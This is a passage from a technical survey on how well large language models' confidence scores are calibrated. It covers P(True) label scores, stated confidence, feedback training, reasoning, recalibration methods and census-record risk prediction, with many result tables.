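In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Matta, Naphade and Zou compared the two-way score with stated confidence. They had a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, answer 1,500 short factual questions from SimpleQA 16 times each. For every answer, they computed the two-way score and asked the model to state a probability. The third method in the table, sampling agreement, is the share of the 16 answers that mean the same thing as the answer being scored.

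| Method | Root-mean-square calibration error | AUROC | Average distance of the summed scores from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.778 | 0.559 | 5.055 |
| Two-way label score | 0.700 | 0.596 | 4.132 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.251 | 0.825 | 0 |

The calibration error here is the square root of the average squared gap. With the same bins, it is never smaller than ECE, so these figures can't be compared directly with those of Yeom and colleagues, but the calibration is still very poor. Stated confidence and the label score were both close to 1 most of the time, whether or not the answer was right.

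For the last column, Matta and colleagues grouped each question's answers by meaning, averaged the scores within each group and added up the averages. Only one answer can be right, so the sum should not exceed 1. It can fall below 1 if the right answer is not among the samples, but never by more than 1. A distance of 4.1 from 1 could arise, for example, if a model gave six different answers to the same question and scored each at 0.85. Sampling agreement has a distance of zero only because its scores add up to 1 by construction, but its higher AUROC is a real advantage. This fits the 2022 finding that repeated answers carry information that a single True/False question does not capture.

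Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw the same thing on MMLU. Averaged over their models, the confidence in a question's four options added up to between about 135% and 315%, depending on the method and on who appeared to have given the answer. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* attributes such inflated scores to models' tendency to affirm any answer they are shown, and proposes rescaling P(True) against the scores of rival answers. If four options score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, dividing each by their sum lowers the first to 0.32. This should help when the right answer is known to be on the list, but if every listed answer is wrong, the rescaled scores still add up to 1.

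The label score was slightly better than stated confidence on SimpleQA, but not on every task. On questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61 for P(True) in three models. For one of them, Google's Gemini, P(True) scored 0.507 and stated confidence scored 0.812.

### What differs from 2022

The newer results are more consistent with the older ones than they seem, because P(True) for a model's own answers was already poorly calibrated in 2022 when the model was given no examples from the task. But the direction of the error has changed. Scores from the 2022 base models clustered near 0.5, while those from recent chat models tend to cluster near 0 or 1.

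Further training is a likely reason. Kadavath and colleagues warned that their methods might work less well on models trained with human feedback, although setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of the one they tested. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They asked about all four options of each MMLU question, so exactly a quarter of the answers were true, and always assigning a probability of 0.25 would give a Brier score of 0.188.

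| Model | Base: ECE / Brier | Instruction-tuned, chat format: ECE / Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 / 0.193 | 0.233 / 0.224 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 / 0.099 | 0.113 / 0.183 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 / 0.173 | 0.214 / 0.215 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 / 0.142 | 0.194 / 0.190 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 / 0.188 | 0.655 / 0.652 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 / 0.180 | 0.318 / 0.317 |

ECE was higher after further training in all six cases. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B comes closest to the 2022 result for supplied answers, with a low ECE and a Brier score far below that of a constant prediction. The base version of Gemma 3 4B has an even lower ECE, but its Brier score is no better than a constant prediction's, so the probabilities it assigns carry almost no information about which option is right.

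Model size also matters, though its effect is harder to isolate. Calibration improved with size in Anthropic's 2022 experiments, and the largest model that Yeom and colleagues tested has 14 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as Anthropic's largest. In the table, the larger base model is much better calibrated for Llama and slightly better for Qwen. The larger Gemma model has a slightly higher ECE but a lower Brier score. Parameter counts are also a poor way to compare the ability of models released four years apart, because developers now train small models on far more text.

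The models that were well calibrated on their own answers in 2022 also depended on seeing twenty solved examples from the same task, and neither Yeom and colleagues nor Matta and colleagues gave their models any. Nobody in these studies tested whether twenty examples would fix the scores of current chat models, though the experiment would be fairly easy to run.

Calibration figures also depend on accurate grading. In the 2022 experiments, software compared trivia answers with the reference text, checked the final number in mathematics problems and ran tests on programs. Yeom and colleagues used another language model to grade TriviaQA and LSQA, and checked a sample of its grades by hand. The model disagreed with the human reviewers on about 10% of the TriviaQA answers and 18% of the LSQA answers. Changing the labels of 10% of the answers can change ECE by at most 0.10, so if the sample is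 representative, grading errors can't explain most of the 0.287 on TriviaQA. On LSQA, they could in principle account for up to 0.18 of the 0.270.

On MMMLU the same grader was much too lenient, accepting 66.0% of the answers in the reviewed sample while the reviewers accepted 37.9%. Yeom and colleagues therefore compared the chosen letter with the answer key instead, which lowered measured accuracy from 0.658 to 0.523. When a model's scores are mostly near 1, a lenient grader makes it look better calibrated than it is. However, reviewers also found major defects in 38 of the 144 translated MMMLU questions they checked, mostly options that no longer matched the original. A model can answer such a question sensibly and still be marked wrong, so the defective questions may account for part of the ECE of 0.369.

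## GPT-4 and later models: feedback training and reasoning

The best-known evidence that feedback training damages calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 some of MMLU's exam questions and recorded the probability it assigned to each of the options A, B, C and D, rather than to "True" and "False". The base model's probabilities generally matched how often those options were correct, but further training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback, made calibration significantly worse.

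Feedback training doesn't seem to have made GPT-4 less knowledgeable, since the versions before and after it did equally well on average on a set of multiple-choice exams.

GPT-4 became less calibrated after preference training, and *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes this loss as universal across different models.

OpenAI did not disclose its training method, so the GPT-4 comparison can't show which stage of training worsened calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) attributes overconfidence to training for reward or preference, whether with the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO or with DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse replies. According to its analysis, supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token prediction on good examples, leads to calibrated confidence. In experiments with Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning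 reduced the calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable.

### Repairing the scores with one temperature

Kadavath and colleagues had already seen this problem in 2022, when they briefly tested a version of their models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities looked very badly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. For a True/False score, this temperature lowers d from 5 to 2 and the score from 0.993 to 0.88.

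Their explanation is that reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward. The formula in the first section shows how this can stretch the log-odds. Training adds to d the difference between the two labels' average rewards, divided by the penalty weight β. Suppose that a correct label earns a reward of 1 and that the base model gives a claim a calibrated score of q. "True" then earns q on average and "False" earns 1 − q, so

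d after training = d before training + (2q − 1)/β

A claim at 0.5 stays there, while likely claims move up and unlikely claims move down. Near 0.5, the shift multiplies the log-odds d by about 1 + 1/(2β), which is 2.5 when β is 1/3. The table shows the effect on four claims with this β.

| Calibrated score before training | Score after training | Score after dividing d by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
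| 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.990 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.9995 | 0.95 |

In this toy model, adjusting the temperature corrects mid-range scores almost perfectly but leaves extreme scores slightly too close to 50%. Real training never reaches the exact optimum and uses more complicated rewards, but the example shows why a single temperature can correct most of the miscalibration.

Dividing by one number won't be enough if training stretched the log-odds by different amounts on different tasks, depending on how strongly it rewarded correct answers to each kind of question. Suppose training multiplied the log-odds by 2.5 on trivia and by 5 on mathematics, and didn't change them on a task it never covered. A claim with a calibrated d of 1 should score 0.73. For such a claim from each task, dividing by 2.5 gives 0.73 on trivia, but 0.88 on mathematics and 0.60 on the third task. If the people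 who rated the outputs liked agreement, training may also have raised d by a constant for every claim, and correcting that requires an offset.

Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. Later models have had much more of this training, so it would be unwise to use a temperature of 2.5 on a current model without checking it on labelled cases.

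### Using the base model as a reference

If the base model is better calibrated than the chat model made from it, it might be possible to use the base model instead of labels to recalibrate the chat model. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to do this in *Calibration without Ground Truth*. They run both models on the same unlabelled questions, assume that the base model is calibrated, and look for the smallest change to the chat model's scores that makes them compatible with that assumption.

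In an example adapted from theirs, a chat model gives half of all claims a score of 0.1 and the other half 0.7, while the base model gives every claim 0.5. The chat model's scores imply that 40% of the claims are true and the base model's imply 50%, so they can't both be calibrated. If half the claims are in fact true, the smallest correction adds 0.1 to each of the chat model's scores, making them 0.2 and 0.8, and lowers the Brier score by 0.01 however the true claims are divided between the two groups. Batch calibration, from the section on GPT-3, also moves the average score, but it assumes that true and false cases are about equally common, whereas this method takes the average from the base model.

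Kong and colleagues tested 8-billion-parameter models from three families on CommonsenseQA and on MMLU-Redux, a re-checked selection of MMLU questions. They scored the answer options rather than "True" and "False". The table gives ECE. The temperature in the fourth column comes from labelled questions. The temperature in the fifth comes from matching the chat model's scores to the base model's on questions where both choose the same answer, an earlier method that also needs no labels.

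| Model and dataset | Base | Chat | Temperature from labels | Temperature from base model | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MMLU-Redux | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.043 | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3, CommonsenseQA | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.027 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| Llama 3.1, MMLU-Redux | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.134 |
| Llama 3.1, CommonsenseQA | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.105 |
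| Ministral 3, MMLU-Redux | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.045 | 0.091 | 0.022 |
| Ministral 3, CommonsenseQA | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.111 | 0.167 | 0.057 |

The base model has a lower ECE than the chat model in all six rows. The new correction removes between 47% and 87% of the chat model's ECE and preserves its accuracy, which is higher than the base model's in five of the six rows. The correction helps least for Llama, where plain temperature scaling works better. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the Llama base model, which gives low confidence to unusually many answers and is therefore a poor reference for the correction. For Ministral on CommonsenseQA, even a temperature fitted with labels leaves an ECE of 0.111, so uniform scaling can't explain all of the miscalibration there.

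Using the method for True/False scores requires access to the base model, which rules out GPT-4 and most other commercial models. The base model also has to be well calibrated on the task. The 2022 base models were not well calibrated for P(True) on their own answers without examples from the task, so they would have been a doubtful reference in the case where a correction is most useful.

### Asking for a number instead

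With a commercial chat model, it may be easier to ask for a written probability than to calculate one from log-likelihoods. In 2023, Tian and colleagues compared the two approaches on ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and other models, using questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ (science exam questions). Stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, often with an ECE 50% lower.

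Tian and colleagues square the gaps in their ECE, so halving it means the typical gap shrank by about 30%. They also had to estimate some of the probabilities by counting repeated replies. Estimates from a few replies scatter around the true probability, which makes scores look more extreme than they are and probably made the probabilities seem somewhat worse calibrated than they were.

Later tests don't show a general advantage for stated confidence. On the SimpleQA questions in the previous section, Matta and colleagues found that stated confidence had a slightly higher calibration error than the two-way label score, and both errors were very large.

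The evidence favours token probabilities for ranking answers, at least when the model answers without reasoning. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B on multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA and of MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU. The token score was the temperature-corrected probability of the chosen option among all the options listed, so this result also concerns answer options rather than "True" and "False". Its AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated on a ten-step verbal scale and 0.51 to 0.68 for confidence stated as a number from 0 to 100. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 wrote "100" for more than 98% of its answers.

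This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, which concerned calibration and not ranking.

Kumaran also found that a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would choose to pass its answer on to a user better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The model made this choice after stating its confidence, in a separate prompt that showed it the answer again and offered "I don't know" as the alternative. Over all 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and scale, including some with reasoning models, the difference in AUROC averaged 0.16. For the option scores, the average difference was close to zero.

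Such a gap could arise simply because the model abstains whenever its confidence is below some threshold, since confidence would then predict abstention better than it predicts correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the option score could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model abstained, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it no longer predicted correctness, with a median of 0.49. If stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should have predicted neither. Stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect the model's tendency to answer rather than abstain, which is not what a success probability should measure.

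### What the label measures after reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this changes the meaning of a label score. If r stands for a piece of reasoning, the overall probability of "True" is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

p(True | claim) = Σ p(r | claim) · p(True | claim, r)

A single run gives only one of the terms p(True | claim, r). For example, the reasoning might favour a claim in 70% of runs and oppose it in the rest, with the model then giving the label that matches its conclusion a probability of 0.999. Each run would have a d of about 6.9 or −6.9, although the average of p(True | claim, r) over many runs would be about 0.70. If the reasoning favoured a second claim in every run, each of those runs would also have a d of about 6.9. One favourable run for each claim would therefore give identical scores, and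 no temperature could separate them.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) measured this effect in vision-language models. It tested four instruction-tuned models on four sets of questions about images, with and without an instruction to think step by step, and compared three kinds of score. The first was the probability of the answer's text, the product of its tokens' probabilities. The second was a two-way score for "yes" and "no" after the model had been shown its answer and asked whether it was confident in it. The third was the share of the model's ten answers to a question that agreed with the most common one. The table shows ECE without reasoning and then with it.

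| Score | InternVL3-9B on MathVista | Average over 16 combinations of model and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer text | 0.047 → 0.200 | 0.25 → 0.32 |
| Two-way yes/no score | 0.247 → 0.243 | 0.34 → 0.33 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.179 → 0.125 | 0.34 → 0.24 |

The increase from 0.047 to 0.200 on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, is for the probability of the answer text, not of a True/False label. The probability of the answer text had the lowest ECE of the three in 13 of the 16 combinations without reasoning, while agreement had the lowest in 13 of the 16 with reasoning. Agreement isn't well calibrated either, with an average ECE of 0.24, because a model can repeat the same mistake in all ten answers.

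The yes/no score is the closest to P(True). In the reasoning condition, the model also wrote out its reasons before the "yes" or "no". The average ECE was already bad and barely changed, but results on individual datasets moved in opposite directions. ECE fell for all four models on MathVista and on a set of expert-level questions, and rose for all four on OK-VQA, which asks general-knowledge questions about photographs. Accuracy may explain part of this, since reasoning lowered every model's accuracy on OK-VQA and mostly raised it on the other two sets. If a model always answers "yes" with near certainty, its ECE nearly equals its error rate, so ECE falls as accuracy rises.

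Ranking is a better test here. Welch and colleagues use a measure that is 1 when right answers are ranked perfectly above wrong ones and 0 when the ranking is random. They compared Qwen3-VL-8B with a version trained to reason. The yes/no score ranked answers worse in the reasoning version on all four datasets. On MathVista, the yes/no score's result fell from 0.47 to 0.29, while agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.77.

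Another experiment supports the idea that the answer repeats what the reasoning has already concluded. Welch and colleagues took OK-VQA answers that Qwen3-VL-8B had mentioned in its reasoning, blanked out every mention and recomputed each answer's probability. On the same ranking measure, the answer's probability had scored 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Blanking out the mentions raised the score to 0.48, while blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so the length of the reasoning doesn't explain the overconfidence.

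Sampling several lines of reasoning is therefore the most dependable remedy in this study, as it was for the safety classifiers that reason before their verdict, but it takes a lot of compute. Even with ten runs, the score for a claim that the model would judge true 70% of the time has a standard error of about 0.14, so it could easily be 0.55 or 0.85.

### Reading the score before the reasoning ends

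Reading the score before the model has settled on its answer takes less computation. Kumaran did this with Gemini 3 Flash and with Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode. For SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, Kumaran cut the finished reasoning off at 95% of its length, added a request for the current answer, and read the probabilities of the options at the next token. The tokens scored were again option labels, but the procedure would also work with "True" and "False".

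The best place to cut the reasoning depends on the task. On a set of very hard questions from SuperGPQA, the models had often not reached a conclusion 95% of the way through their reasoning, and Gemini's option scores at that point had an AUROC of about 0.52, close to chance. Scores read after the reasoning had ended had an AUROC of 0.58. Someone without labelled cases cannot tell which position is better.

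Even with these adjustments, token scores lost the advantage they had in models without reasoning. Kumaran had both measures for seven combinations of reasoning model and dataset, and stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four of them.

*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) also tracked confidence through the reasoning, using Qwen2.5-7B on 300 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. It measured confidence as the average log-likelihood of the tokens in each step, converted to a number between 0 and 1. The expected calibration error (ECE) of this score was 0.186 at the first step and 0.312 at the eighth. This is weak evidence of growing overconfidence, because the conversion put every first-step score between 0.802 and 0.818. When scores vary so little, the ECE is just the gap between them and the model's accuracy, which was 63% overall. Also, only long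 solutions have an eighth step, and those probably belong to harder problems. The study also tested a measure closer to True/False scores, the probability of "Yes" when the model judged its own solution. Its correlation with correctness was −0.02, no better than guessing.

A score taken before any reasoning avoids saturation altogether, but it is closer to P(IK) than to P(True). *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the chance that a model will solve a problem from the chance that a particular answer is right. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the best score before reasoning is 0.75 for all eight, while a perfect judge of the finished answers would give 1 to the six correct answers and 0 to the other two.

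Finlay and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to state both numbers, with an added reward of 1 − (p − t)² for each, where p is the stated probability and t is the share of successful attempts for the early number and 1 or 0 for the late one. Unlike a reward for correct answers alone, this reward is highest on average when p equals the true chance of success. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve calibration if the reward favors calibrated probabilities. On a set of mathematics problems, the method gave a model with 7 billion parameters an ECE 52.5% lower than the best method that trained only one number. But it relies on stated confidence and requires training on problems with known answers, so it doesn't help someone who can't train the model.

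### Getting log-likelihoods from commercial interfaces

A user can compute a label score only if the company that runs the model returns the log-likelihoods of the labels. Kumaran's study gives examples from mid-2026. OpenAI's interface returned them for GPT-4o, and Google's cloud service Vertex AI returned them for Qwen 3 235B, with and without reasoning. They were also available for Gemini 3 Flash, but through an internal Google interface, so outside customers may not be able to get them.

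Suitable log-likelihoods were not available for two other reasoning models, Kimi K2 Think and GPT-oss-120B. Kimi ran on Vertex AI, as Qwen did, so access can differ between models on the same service. Kimi and GPT-oss both have downloadable weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run them and read every logit.

Companies change what their interfaces return, so a test request is useful before building anything on label scores. The two-way score is usable if the reply lists both labels and their combined probability is high. If the service hides the log-likelihoods, the user can instead ask the same question repeatedly and count the "True" replies. For a claim with a score of 0.70, twenty replies give a standard error of about 0.10. Twenty replies are too few to distinguish 0.99 from 0.999, since both scores will usually produce "True" every time.

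## Census records and dice: outcomes that are uncertain in themselves

Most of the questions in the tests so far have fixed answers. A model that knew all the answers would give every claim a probability close to 0 or 1 and be perfectly calibrated. But the best probability for "The next roll of this die will be a six" is 1/6, however much the model knows.

### Two reasons for a score of 0.5

A model might score a claim at 0.5 because the outcome itself is uncertain, as with a coin about to be tossed, or because the model lacks information about a fact, such as whether an obscure battle took place before 1700. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic, and the score alone doesn't distinguish between them.

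The Brier score makes the difference precise. Suppose that a share p of all cases with the same prompt are true, and that the model gives them a score of s. The average squared error is then

(s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the model's error, and the second is the uncertainty in the outcome, which no model can remove. For a trivia question, p is 0 or 1, so the second term is zero. For a fair coin, p is 0.5, so the second term is 0.25. A Brier score of 0.25 is the best possible on coin tosses, but on trivia questions a model would get the same score by always answering 0.5.

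A model can be calibrated on one kind of question but not the other. Suppose a model always gives the label it favors a probability of 0.98. If it gets 98% of trivia questions right, it is well calibrated on them. If the same model predicts events that happen 70% of the time, it is overconfident by 28 percentage points, even if it always picks the likelier outcome. Conversely, a model could give accurate odds for dice and still give a popular misconception a probability of 0.95.

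An outcome's uncertainty also depends on what the prompt contains. A person's income last year is a fixed fact, but their age and occupation don't determine it. If the prompt gives only those two details, a calibrated score should match the share of people with that age and occupation who earn more than $50,000. Further details would reduce the uncertainty.

### Predicting income from a census record

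*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) used the 2018 American Community Survey, a US Census survey with about 3.2 million respondents, to test whether models can do this. The main task was to predict, from ten details about an employed person, whether that person earned more than $50,000. The details included age, education, occupation, working hours, sex and race.

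The prompt begins by explaining that the data describe a survey respondent and that "the survey was conducted among US residents in 2018". This matters because the same record could imply a different probability in another country or year. The rest looks like this, with an invented record and seven of the ten details left out:

```
Information about this person:
- The age is: 42 years old.
- The occupation is: Electrician.
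- The usual number of hours worked per week is: 45 hours.
...
Question: What was this person's total income during the past 12 months?
A: Above $50,000.
B: Below $50,000.
Answer:
```

The score is the probability of the letter for "Above" divided by the combined probability of A and B. Cruz and colleagues also ran the prompt with the options swapped and averaged the two scores to cancel any preference for a letter or position. Suppose "Above" is A in the original order, and the model gives A 0.52 and B 0.28 for the electrician's record. The score is 0.52/0.80 = 0.65. With the options swapped, "Above" is B, and the model gives A 0.44 and B 0.36, so the score is 0.36/0.80 = 0.45. The average is 0.55.

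The researchers tested GPT-4o mini and the base and instruction-tuned versions of eight open models on 160,000 records. For comparison, they trained two conventional statistical models, logistic regression and XGBoost, on 1.5 million other records. The table gives AUROC, ECE and Brier score, in that order.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.86 / 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.86 / 0.27 / 0.27 |
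| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.85 / 0.17 / 0.19 | 0.85 / 0.21 / 0.22 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.83 / 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.86 / 0.16 / 0.18 |
| Yi 34B | 0.85 / 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.86 / 0.19 / 0.19 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 / 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.85 / 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 / 0.20 / 0.23 | 0.83 / 0.21 / 0.22 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.76 / 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.84 / 0.61 / 0.59 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.62 / 0.14 / 0.25 | 0.73 / 0.63 / 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 0.85 / 0.24 / 0.24 |

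Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.79, an ECE of 0.03 and a Brier score of 0.18. XGBoost had 0.90, 0.00 and 0.13. Most of the language models ranked people better than logistic regression did, without any training on the task, but their probabilities were much worse. About 37% of the respondents earned more than $50,000, so assigning everyone a probability of 0.37 would give a Brier score of 0.233. Eight of the 17 language models had a worse Brier score.

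### Opposite errors before and after instruction tuning

The base models' scores clustered around 0.5, while the instruction-tuned models often gave scores near 0 or 1. The difference is clearest in Llama 3 70B, because its base and tuned versions have the same AUROC. On average, the base version's confidence in the more likely label was 0.07 below its accuracy, while the tuned version's was 0.22 above. A temperature above 1 would help the tuned version but make the base version even less confident.

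Some base models also leaned heavily towards one answer. Llama 3 8B had an AUROC of 0.81 but an accuracy of only 38%, about what it would get by predicting a high income for everyone. So these base models would be poor references for recalibrating chat models, although GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on exam questions.

Cruz and colleagues also varied how much information they gave Mixtral 8x7B about each person, starting with only place of birth and race and adding two details at a time. Place of birth and race are weak predictors of income, so with only those two, a calibrated model should give nearly everyone a score close to 0.37. Both versions became less confident with fewer details, but the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version and from 0.16 to 0.41 for the tuned one. For a calibrated score, the variance equals the Brier score of a constant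 prediction minus the score's own Brier score. For XGBoost with all ten details, that is 0.233 − 0.13, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.32, so even the base version's widest spread, 0.06, was far too narrow.

Asking for a written probability improved calibration for most of the tuned models. ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.05 for GPT-4o mini, from 0.21 to 0.11 for the instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B, and from 0.18 to 0.08 for GPT-4o, which Cruz and colleagues added in the final version of the paper. Ranking got slightly worse, probably because the models wrote only a few different numbers, so many people tied. GPT-4o mini's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.83. Results for base models were mixed, and Mistral 7B's ECE rose from 0.20 to 0.36.

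The improvement probably arises because the two prompts call for different answers. For a person with a 40% chance of a high income, the best letter is the one for "Below", and training for reward favours choosing it with near certainty, whereas the best written probability is 0.4.

Even a model with the right average score can be wrong about particular groups. The instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B scored Black respondents 0.17 lower on average than Asian respondents with the same actual chance of a high income. This was the largest such gap in the study, and a single offset can't correct it.

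The letter scores ranked people well on income, but not on every other outcome in the survey. In predicting whether a person aged 18 to 35 had moved house in the past year, no language model's letter scores had an AUROC above 0.58, compared with 0.61 for logistic regression and 0.74 for XGBoost.

When an interface returns only the most likely tokens, the software that Cruz and colleagues released gives a missing label a probability of about 0, according to its documentation, socialfoundations' *folktexts package*. This can produce a false 0 or 1 when the label mass is low.

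### Large differences between tasks

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) used the same software on 31 datasets from medicine, finance, transport and other fields. Each prompt contained a description of the dataset, one record written out as text, a question with two lettered options, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. The score again came from the probabilities of the two letters. The table shows AUROC and ECE for six of the datasets.

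| Prediction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast mass is malignant | 0.99 / 0.04 | 0.81 / 0.57 | 0.94 / 0.43 |
| Mushroom is poisonous | 1.00 / 0.21 | 0.89 / 0.29 | 0.69 / 0.17 |
| Customer opens a term deposit | 0.85 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.11 | 0.55 / 0.09 |
| California housing value is above $200,000 | 0.89 / 0.17 | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.47 / 0.11 |
| Intensive-care patient develops sepsis within six hours | 0.66 / 0.13 | 0.59 / 0.03 | 0.60 / 0.24 |
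| Diabetic patient returns to hospital within 30 days | 0.49 / 0.13 | 0.50 / 0.10 | 0.52 / 0.19 |

The models often ranked cases well but were poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Llama ranked breast masses almost perfectly but had an ECE of 0.43. GPT-4o mini had an ECE of only 0.03 on sepsis but hardly separated the patients who developed it from those who didn't. Across all 31 datasets, the median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama.

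The errors also differed from those that Cruz and colleagues emphasised, where scores were too extreme at both ends. On many datasets, a model's scores were either too high or too low across almost their whole range. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models often identify which details matter but misjudge how common the outcome is.

That kind of error is easier to correct without labelled cases, because the overall frequency of an outcome is often public. Suppose nearly all of a model's scores are close to 0.6, but official statistics show that the outcome occurs in 20% of cases. An offset of about −1.8 would lower the average score to 0.2, whereas batch calibration, described in the section on GPT-3, would move it to about 0.5.

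### Signs of a good ranking without labels

Ren and colleagues also looked for ways to tell in advance whether a model would do well on a task. They added 285 tasks by hiding one of the other columns in a dataset and asking the model to predict it, which brought the total to 316.

Good performance on one column was weak evidence of good performance on others in the same dataset. For GPT-4o mini, differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variation in AUROC, and the rest was between columns of the same dataset. Some of the variation between columns arose because certain columns are harder for any method to predict. When each AUROC was divided by the one XGBoost achieved with labelled data, differences between datasets accounted for 53% of the variation.

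A model's prediction of its own AUROC, or its rating of its skill at a task, was almost uninformative for the three weaker models and only slightly informative for GPT-4o. The best simple signal was the standard deviation of the model's scores over unlabelled records, since a model that gives nearly everyone the same score probably can't tell them apart. On the 31 original tasks, this standard deviation explained 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's AUROC and 27% of the variation in Llama's. GPT-4o mini's AUROC averaged 0.72 over all 316 tasks and 0.84 over those where the standard deviation was at least 0.4.

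However, this signal predicts ranking, not calibration, and the two can conflict. The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 0.5, reached when half of them are 0 and half are 1. A value of 0.4 therefore means that most scores are fairly close to 0 or 1. This is a good sign for ranking, but it can also indicate overconfidence when outcomes are truly uncertain.

Within a task, GPT-4o mini and Llama were usually more accurate on the records with more extreme scores, especially on tasks where they ranked well. Such scores can help decide which cases to pass to a person, even if a score of 0.95 doesn't mean a 95% chance. All the datasets come from public sources, so some may have been in the models' training data, and results on private data could be worse.

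### Odds stated in the prompt

With census records, a model could score badly because it doesn't know how much electricians earn. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) removed this possibility in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* by putting the odds in the prompt. In one example, a bag contains 98 blue and 99 red marbles, Tommy takes one without looking, and the text stops just before its colour. The probability that the next word is "red" should be 99/197, or 0.503, but GPT-4o gave it 0.997.

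They tested 12 chat models and the base versions of eight of them. They explicitly told the chat models to match their token probabilities to the numbers. They added up the probabilities of different spellings, such as "red" and "Red", and reported the label mass separately rather than normalising over the two colours. On the marble problems and similar ones, the label mass ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 for base models and from 0.54 to 1.00 for chat models.

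Their measure is the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. When there are two colours and the label mass is 1, as it is for the GPT models here, dividing this distance by √2 gives the average error in the probability of either colour. The table shows that error for the GPT models and for some simple rules.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Give the more numerous colour 0.7 | 0.11 |
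| Give both colours 0.5 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.30 |
| Give the more numerous colour 1 | 0.33 |
| Give the first colour 1 | 0.50 |

All four models did worse than a baseline that ignores the numbers and splits the probability evenly. They also did worse on word problems with the same numbers, such as one about which kind of tree lightning struck. But the GPT models put less total probability on the two labels there, and the measure counts the missing probability as an error. Normalising over the two labels would have separated this error from wrong odds.

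Another task, closer to rolling a die, was to give a whole number drawn uniformly from a short range. A calibrated model would give its most likely number a probability of 23% on average. Base models gave it 28% and chat models 66%. The chat models were far too confident, as they were with the census records, but here the base models were much closer to the right spread.

### Words, order and the frequency of numbers

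Details that should be irrelevant had large effects. The next table shows the two-way score for the first colour in a problem with 51 items of that colour and 98 of a second, calculated from the probabilities that Lovering and colleagues report for six open models. The score should be 51/149, or 0.34, whatever the colours are.

| Model | 51 purple, 98 white | 51 white, 98 purple |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.03 |
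| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 1.00 | 0.95 |

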